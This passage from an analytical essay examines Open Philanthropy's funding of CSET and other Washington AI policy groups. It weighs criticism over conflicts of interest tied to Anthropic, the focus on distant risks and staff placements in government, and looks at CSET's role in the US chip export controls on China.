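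The charge of concealment is much weaker against CSET. Muehlhauser announced the founding grant on the day the centre opened, and the Post named the donors that same week. The harder issue is CSET's dependence on one donor. Tessa Baker, CSET's spokeswoman, told Politico that the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and nobody has published evidence that Open Philanthropy dictated either. But people who get nearly all their money from one donor can usually guess what the donor would like. CSET took its 2021 renewal as approval of its policy outcomes, so its staff knew that their main funder cared about those outcomes.

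The best example of concealment in the Politico article involves RAND in 2023, more than a year after the 2019 to 2021 grants. Matheny was running RAND by then, and Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million that spring. In April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed members of a rival philanthropic network a proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said about 40 congressional staff had already seen it, and he asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND responded that the proposal was unfinished and that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings.

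Four days after the Politico story, Lazzaro (2023) called the operation covert in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, and compared it with ordinary technology lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than CSET's founding grant provided over five years. Open Philanthropy's spending was modest by comparison. However, Lazzaro could quote the companies' figure because lobbyists have to report what they spend, and no comparable public register covers fellowships and think tank grants.

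### The Anthropic investment

Stretton's objection is most serious if the funder stands to gain from the policies. The main reason to think it does is its ties to Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Moskovitz invested in the company's first fundraising round, which raised $124 million that year. In October 2023 Muehlhauser held one of its four board seats, according to Politico. Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been roommates with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September 2023 Matheny joined a five-member trust that has a role in the company's governance. RAND said it had reviewed his appointment for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial stake in the company.

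The dates matter here, because several of the grants came before the company existed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, leads a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives OpenAI $30 million |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy founds CSET with $55 million |
| 2020 | Most of the smaller Washington grants |
| Early 2021 | Moskovitz invests in Anthropic |
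| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy gives CSET its larger renewal |
| 2025 | Moskovitz transfers his Anthropic stake to charity |

A stake in Anthropic cannot explain why Open Philanthropy founded CSET or made its 2020 grants. It could in principle have influenced the August 2021 renewal and the fellowship. The ties to OpenAI are older, but Levine said the $30 million was a grant for safety work and bought no equity. Altman invested in Moskovitz's company, which may have created goodwill but gave Moskovitz no share of OpenAI.

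Levine called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the funder or its grantees. Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested for the same reason he gave to charity, to make transformative AI safer, and pledged to put any returns back into his philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner, in 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Politico had put his fortune at nearly $19 billion in 2023, so the stake was probably a small part of it.

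Personal greed is therefore a poor explanation for the grants. But the pledge and the transfer do not remove another conflict of interest, and the transfer may even bring it closer to the grantmaking. One of Moskovitz's charities now has more to give away if Anthropic prospers, and Anthropic's prospects depend partly on AI policy. Levine's assurance that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic also leaves a conflict unaddressed. As a director, Muehlhauser owed duties to the company whether or not he owned shares in it, and he was also choosing whom to fund to advise on the rules for its industry.

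Some effective altruists accepted this criticism. One commenter on the movement's main forum, who thought critics often sneered at effective altruism, called the concern about investments, board seats and marriage very reasonable. The commenter also guessed, with about 70% confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with how other companies and foundations seek influence in Congress, though nobody in the discussion had made that comparison.

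The policy in dispute in 2023 was AI licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench the leaders, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Paul Scharre of CNAS, whose projects Open Philanthropy had funded in 2020, was among those who later advocated licensing. Levine answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the companies that build them, not small firms.

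Who is right depends on which models the rules cover. A licence required only for the largest models costs the leading companies money first, but it also makes catching up with them more expensive. The companies themselves disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". Some of Open Philanthropy's grantees promoted licensing even though Clark had publicly rejected it, which would be odd if they were working for Anthropic's benefit.

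### Attention to distant risks

Raji's larger worry was that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from regulating harms AI systems were already causing, such as biased results, misinformation and weakened privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He asked how likely the predicted disasters were and what the claims were based on.

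Venkatasubramanian's argument about timing is his more persuasive one. He said Congress has little patience for technology and might give AI one burst of attention before moving on. In that case, a hearing on engineered pandemics would use up time that could have gone to discrimination in hiring. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can and should study both kinds of risk at once, which is true but doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's concern about legislators' limited attention.

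Some evidence suggests that the warnings reached lawmakers. After Alstott and others testified in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said their testimony had underscored the fright he already felt. The same month, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing at the Capitol on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this alliance was far behind in money and organisation. That imbalance is plausible, but neither she nor Venkatasubramanian pointed to a bill on present harms that failed because Congress was busy with distant ones.

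The early grantees' work counts against this objection. Open Philanthropy did not require them to share its interest in transformative AI, and Levine said in 2023 that many did not share its worries about catastrophe. Baker said some CSET researchers emphasised the harms AI was already doing, and CSET's 2021 publications support her. Buchanan and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, an early language model, could write disinformation. They had it produce tweets that pushed a chosen story and add a partisan slant to news articles. Raji's list of neglected harms included misinformation. Another CSET paper that year introduced policymakers to AI ethics.

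This is only a partial answer. Much of what CSET published in 2021 dealt with the Chinese military's use of AI, arms control, the reliability of AI systems and where AI researchers want to live. These were current concerns for national security officials, but they had little bearing on someone denied a loan by a faulty algorithm. Raji's criticism is stronger as an objection to Open Philanthropy's choice to build a security think tank than as a claim that CSET spent its early years warning about extinction.

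### Cruz's letters

Criticism from the right began with a different complaint about the same network, over federal staffing. In July 2024 Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four federal agencies about how they had staffed the work required by President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* explains his reasoning. The order called for more than 100 actions, and the White House said the agencies had met their deadlines so far while hiring only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected that outsiders had done much of the remaining work under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the federal government.

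In the letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz wrote that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" at the National Security Council and two departments. Cruz concluded that large AI companies were in effect shaping policy from the inside, but his support for this is thin. He cited a New York Post article for the claim about Moskovitz, and the critics he mentions come from the Politico investigation. Moskovitz had invested in an AI company but did not run one, and a nonprofit's fellows are not its employees. The letter does not mention Buchanan or CSET.

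Cruz's criticism of record-keeping was better supported. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had seen advantages in the lending programme in 2022 but found that the government's personnel office did not know how often agencies used it. Neither Cruz nor the administration's defenders could therefore say how common such arrangements were.

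Cruz then widened his investigation, asking Matheny in September to explain RAND's part in drafting the executive order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). The Washington Examiner had reported that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses informed a major executive action due from the White House the following week. Late in 2024 Cruz also asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups had failed to register as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) singles out GovAI, the British research centre that Open Philanthropy had supported in 2020.

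Cruz and the academic critics quoted by Politico wanted opposite things. Cruz thought the executive order would smother AI companies and dismissed "algorithmic discrimination" as an alarmist phrase. Raji and Venkatasubramanian thought Washington was neglecting problems that included discrimination by algorithms. Their accounts of how the network gained access are compatible, but they contradict each other on which way it pushed policy.

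### How Buchanan reached the White House

The most detailed evidence of that access appeared in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner reported on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET and asked him to help write the administration's AI policy. Buchanan had directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. He went on to help design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

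Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, whereas Cruz had described an arrangement in which a donor pays for a civil servant.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had taken leave from his professorship, followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts, as Congress intended.

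The documents show that staff moved from CSET, an Open Philanthropy grantee, to the White House. CSET's founding director went first and then hired a senior colleague from the centre. Other CSET staff also moved into government. These moves were consistent with the grant, since preparing people for such jobs was one of CSET's stated goals. Critics are entitled to dislike that goal, but those who present the moves as a discovery are describing something CSET had said it planned to do.

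The documents do not show Moskovitz, Tuna or anyone at Open Philanthropy telling Buchanan what to recommend. The Washington Examiner itself cautioned that his and Matheny's ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated their views. Records of hiring and pay would seldom reveal such pressure even if it existed, so they cannot rule it out. Anthropic's support for the chip limits does not show such pressure either. The company wrote its letter in 2025, years after Buchanan joined the government, and many people with no connection to Anthropic favoured the same limits.

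Donors can have influence without giving orders. As the newspaper noted, they often choose people who already agree with them, which can make wealthy people's preferences more prominent in policy debates. Open Philanthropy picked Matheny partly for his outlook and gave him the money to hire a staff, from which he later recruited for the White House. Measuring the effect would require knowing who would otherwise have had Buchanan's job and what that person would have advised. Buchanan was already a Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft when CSET opened, so he might have reached the White House anyway, though less easily without a former CSET director there to hire him.

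## Whether CSET eased or sharpened rivalry with China

Buchanan's work on chip limits also bears on one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET, which was that it thought security officials put too much faith in technological superiority. If CSET mainly helped those officials pursue superiority more skilfully, the grant worked against one of its purposes, even if the research was good.

### The accusation and the defence

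Most of this argument dates from after October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in February 2024, accused effective altruist think tanks of presenting AI as a new arms race. Its writer thought the restrictions showed every sign of having been carefully directed by CSET. People from the centre had held White House posts from which they could shape the rule, and they had already written at length about using export controls to hold back Chinese AI.

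Effective altruists had a similar argument on their main forum in November 2024, after a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project" to build highly capable AI. One commenter had heard that leading policy people around Open Philanthropy had been hawkish on China for years, but thought the rumour was only 50% likely to be true. The critics had a stronger case on the export controls. They called these a central example of hawkishness because, they said, the main motive was to beat China in AI.

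Another participant remembered CSET as strongly opposed to escalation. This participant said that CSET's early research showed Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed, and that effective altruists supported the work because they thought false fears made an arms race more likely. The participant admitted that the export controls were harder to classify, but said they set China back without necessarily speeding up American AI.

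These were recollections and rumours from people who mostly had not worked at CSET. CSET's publications from 2019 to 2021 are better evidence, and they support parts of both accounts.

### Chinese spending, technology transfer and immigration

The best example in CSET's defence is a short paper, *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), which estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. Acharya and Arnold had only low to moderate confidence in that estimate, but were more confident that the true figure was not in the tens of billions. A speaker at a US Air Force event had predicted that Chinese spending on AI would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*.

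Acharya and Arnold reached their estimate of China's AI spending by comparing the national expenditure report with government agencies' calls for funding and researchers' descriptions of funded projects, as MIT Technology Review explained. Most of the money seemed to go to non-military work. The United States planned to put most of its AI budget into defence, so it might well have been outspending China on military AI. The Air Force figure may have covered more than government research, but their estimate still gave officials a good reason to doubt the largest numbers in circulation.

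In 2021 CSET researchers reviewed more than 18,300 contracts awarded by the Chinese military and concluded that it might be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more, the South China Morning Post reported. Another CSET study had found China behind, but the two measured different things in different years, so both could be right. They suggest that CSET's conclusions depended more on its data than on a fixed position on China.

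*China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) is harder to classify as easing or sharpening the rivalry. Hannas and Chang used Chinese government plans, websites and other Chinese-language sources to study how China obtains AI knowledge from abroad. They concluded that espionage was not the main route and that most of the important methods were legal, such as joint research, company purchases and study abroad, though many of the transfers went unmonitored. They also thought Americans were wrong to dismiss China as a copycat that could never innovate.

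That corrected one error, but it hardly made China look less threatening. Hannas and Chang described a system of recruitment programmes, technology transfer centres and associations of Chinese professionals in the United States, some with a claimed membership of over 10,000. They classed many of these channels as "extralegal", meaning that outsiders could not tell whether the transfers were legal. Their account could easily make a reader more suspicious of Chinese scientists in America. Their recommendations were milder than their findings. They proposed collecting better data, setting standards for judging transfers, explaining American concerns, admitting more skilled immigrants and expanding American science.

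In the same month, Arnold, Heston and colleagues (2019) warned about the harm such suspicion could do in *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*. They used agency data and conversations with people in AI and immigration to examine whether American policy was driving talent away. In 2017, 62% of doctoral students in computer science and related subjects were foreigners without permanent residence. Companies with active AI programmes hired more than 34,000 workers on H-1B visas from 2015 to 2018, but one large employer got places for only 50 to 60% of its applicants in the annual lottery. Canada could process many skilled workers' permits in two weeks, while an H-1B application could take six months or more.

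Arnold and colleagues recommended new visa routes for AI students, workers and entrepreneurs. They also asked Congress and the agencies to review visa restrictions meant to stop technology transfer, saying the restrictions were causing serious harm. These recommendations went against prevailing opinion in 2019. Toner later told Wiblin in an interview that people in Washington commonly believed skilled immigration helped the economy but could only hurt national security.

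Even so, the case for openness rested on preserving "America's AI advantage", and reporters presented such findings as part of a contest. Axios' *Immigration policy could handicap the U.S. in the AI talent race* (2019) described a "critical geopolitical race" in which American dominance was slipping. CSET also listed *A magnet for overseas talent, US might lose AI race* (2019), which covered a companion paper. In 2025, Toner objected to the word "race" because a race has a finish line and AI may not. CSET did not write the headlines, but its researchers' arguments in 2019 fitted them.

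### The machines that make chips

CSET's most consequential work on China concerned semiconductors. Dewey Murdick, its second director, told Schneider in the ChinaTalk interview *CSET* that the centre had given Saif Khan, a former patent attorney, several years to study the subject. Khan looked for the weakest point in China's chip industry and settled on chipmaking equipment.

In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), Khan, Mann and Peterson mapped the whole industry using company accounts and trade data, mostly from 2019. They worked out each country's share of every stage of production and weighted it by how much value that stage adds. Design, for example, adds 29.8% of the value and American firms do 47% of it, so design contributes about 14 percentage points to the American total. The United States accounted for 39% of the industry's total value added, its allies for 53% and China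 for 6%. Khan, Mann and Peterson assigned each firm to the country where it had its headquarters, which they acknowledged was an imperfect guide to national strength.

The more useful result for policy was a list of chokepoints, things a country needs to make advanced chips but can get only from the United States and its allies. Chinese firms had about 1% of the market for tools used in chip factories. The most important chokepoint was photolithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light.

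Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, turned this map into a plan with an order of steps:

1. The United States and its allies would deny advanced equipment and materials to Chinese chip factories.
2. If that proved impossible or failed, they would restrict the software and licensed designs that Chinese engineers use to design chips.
3. If either approach kept China dependent on imported chips, they would block sales for dangerous uses, such as nuclear weapons design and surveillance, while broadly allowing peaceful commercial sales.

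If China has to buy its best chips abroad, the sellers have a say in how it uses them. China's subsidies were also poorly targeted for ending that dependence. Of an initial $12.7 billion, 65% went to chip factories and only 8% to equipment and materials, so the new factories would still need foreign machines. Khan reported CSET's estimate that China would need at least a decade to build its own commercial extreme ultraviolet machines, and might never succeed.

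He insisted that the producing countries act together or not at all, because a broad American ban could send customers to foreign suppliers and damage American firms. The effects also depended on which generations of chips the controls covered. Engineers label these generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. A cut-off at 28 nanometres would have held China further back than one at 16, but it would have put an estimated $7.5 billion of equipment sales to China in 2021 at risk, compared with $1.1 billion.

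In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser praised both reports and guessed that a few semiconductor companies might be among those making the most important decisions about transformative AI. If so, a funder worried about the far future had good reason to pay for a study of lithography. But Danzig's warning that a country can have the better technology and still suffer an accident applies to that study too. Khan wanted leverage partly to keep China from using AI to start arms races, and he assumed that democracies would use the technology safely.

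### From the reports to the October 2022 rule

In September 2020, while he still ran CSET, Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support joint controls with allies on chip-making equipment. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, whose final report in March 2021 recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. The commission also wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse China export licenses for the best lithography machines by default. It reached much the same conclusion as CSET, but not independently, since Matheny belonged to both and the commission cited CSET's research.

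Khan testified to the Senate that March, telling senators to control exports tightly but also to look for ways to work with China on building confidence and avoiding a race to the bottom. In April 2021 he joined the National Security Council as its director for technology and national security. Matheny and Buchanan were also in the White House by then, but Matheny left in June 2022, four months before the rule. Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department under Obama, joined CSET as a fellow in February 2022 and publicly supported the rule after it came out.

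The Commerce Department issued the rule on 7 October 2022. It is close to Khan's plan on equipment but goes well beyond it on chips.

| Issue | Khan, January 2021 | Commerce Department, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for Chinese-owned factories | Presume denial below a chosen cut-off; 28 or 16 nanometres would work best over time | Presumed denial for factories making advanced processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below |
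| Foreign-owned factories in China | Could be exempt if they follow the rules | Case-by-case review |
| Allies | Act together or not at all | The United States acted first; Japan and the Netherlands tightened their rules in 2023 |
| Advanced chips | Allow civilian sales; block military, surveillance and similar uses | Licences required for the most powerful chips, including for civilian buyers |

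Jacobin's suggestion that CSET directed the rule is therefore too strong. The ban on selling the most powerful AI chips to ordinary Chinese companies was the part most visibly aimed at Chinese AI, and Khan had advised against a ban that broad. The critics have a good case on equipment, because a CSET researcher proposed the policy and was later working on technology at the White House when the government adopted a very similar one.

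### How much a think tank could change

CSET may not have had much effect on the rivalry in either direction. A longtime CIA analyst of China, responding to a proposal for more philanthropic funding of China research, thought donors had very little chance of changing American or Chinese policy enough to reduce the danger. The analyst believed that material interests, ideology and the self-interest of organisations drive such policy, and that better facts rarely change it. The analyst still favoured funding the research.

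No think tank controlled the process that produced the Biden administration's chip rules. Greg Allen, an expert on the controls, told ChinaTalk that the rules came out of negotiations among the Commerce, State and Defense departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House, with industry and the Japanese and Dutch governments also involved.

American policy was hardening before CSET published on chips. The first Trump administration had acted against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to export its most advanced machines to China. That October the Commerce Department restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations over abuses in Xinjiang, some of them surveillance companies working on AI, as CSET noted at the time. CNAS also recommended keeping control of chokepoints and slowing China's progress, though it too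 had received Open Philanthropy funding.

Some kind of chip control was therefore likely without CSET, but the details were less certain. To slow China's chip industry, officials had to know which of several dozen kinds of machine to restrict and which allies made them, and few had time to find out. CSET sent this information to the Commerce bureau that writes the controls, including a table of market shares for each type of tool. CSET probably influenced the design of the policy more than the decision to have one, though nobody has published a record of the drafting that would settle the matter.

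### Machines, chips and muddled goals

Toner, by then CSET's interim director, defended the work on equipment in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She judged any export control by what the buyer would do instead. Banning light bulb sales to a country achieves nothing, she said, because it can buy them elsewhere, but a country refused the best lithography machines has no other supplier. It keeps buying American chips, and the United States keeps its advantage. She found controls on chips more complicated, with more trade-offs, and thought the long argument over them had drawn attention away from the machines. Her colleagues were asking why officials had granted so many equipment licences.

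She also thought the equipment controls had done little to antagonise China. Its leaders had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would try to cut them off, and the action against ZTE and Huawei had confirmed this. She granted that the chip controls had probably affected relations somewhat, but said China had not escalated much in response at the time.

Her point about timing is fair, but the equipment controls are unlikely to have seemed mild in Beijing. Khan expected them to freeze China's advanced manufacturing or even shrink it, as machines wore out and Chinese firms failed to repair them. A government that already expected hostility would see the controls as further confirmation and as another reason to build its own industry.

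On the test that Open Philanthropy set, CSET's record is mixed but leans towards the critics' view. Its researchers deflated some exaggerated fears and argued for continuing to admit Chinese students when that was unpopular. But no major policy change followed from that work, while the government adopted much of what they proposed for keeping China behind. One participant in the 2024 forum exchange suggested that this was because seeming soft on China is very damaging for people who work in Washington. An organisation that picks many of its topics by listening to officials would feel that pressure too.

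A lead over China could still make AI safer if American developers used the extra time to be careful, but officials never agreed on what the chip controls were for. Toner recalled that officials first spoke of Chinese weapons and human rights abuses, although the large data-centre chips they restricted are of limited use for either. They then spoke of stopping China from building very advanced AI, which she thought made the most sense. By 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was measuring success by America's share of the chip market, which is a reason to sell China more chips. Two CSET fellows, Emily Weinstein and Tim Hwang, had already raised the problem of unclear goals with Schneider (2022) a month after the rule came out. The controls are a good example of sign uncertainty because a policy without an agreed aim is hard to judge, even afterwards.

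In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the AI diffusion rule, a Biden measure from that January that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The October 2022 controls were separate and stayed in place, but the administration later loosened them for chips. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would deny export licenses for chips of about that level and began reviewing applications case by case.

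A former Biden official told ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that there were signs the controls were working. Toner told Wiblin in September 2025 that the controls had made it very hard for Chinese companies to get as much computing power as their American competitors. She estimated that China was about nine months behind in AI, possibly more. A nine-month lead leaves little time to be careful, and some of it would probably have existed without the controls.
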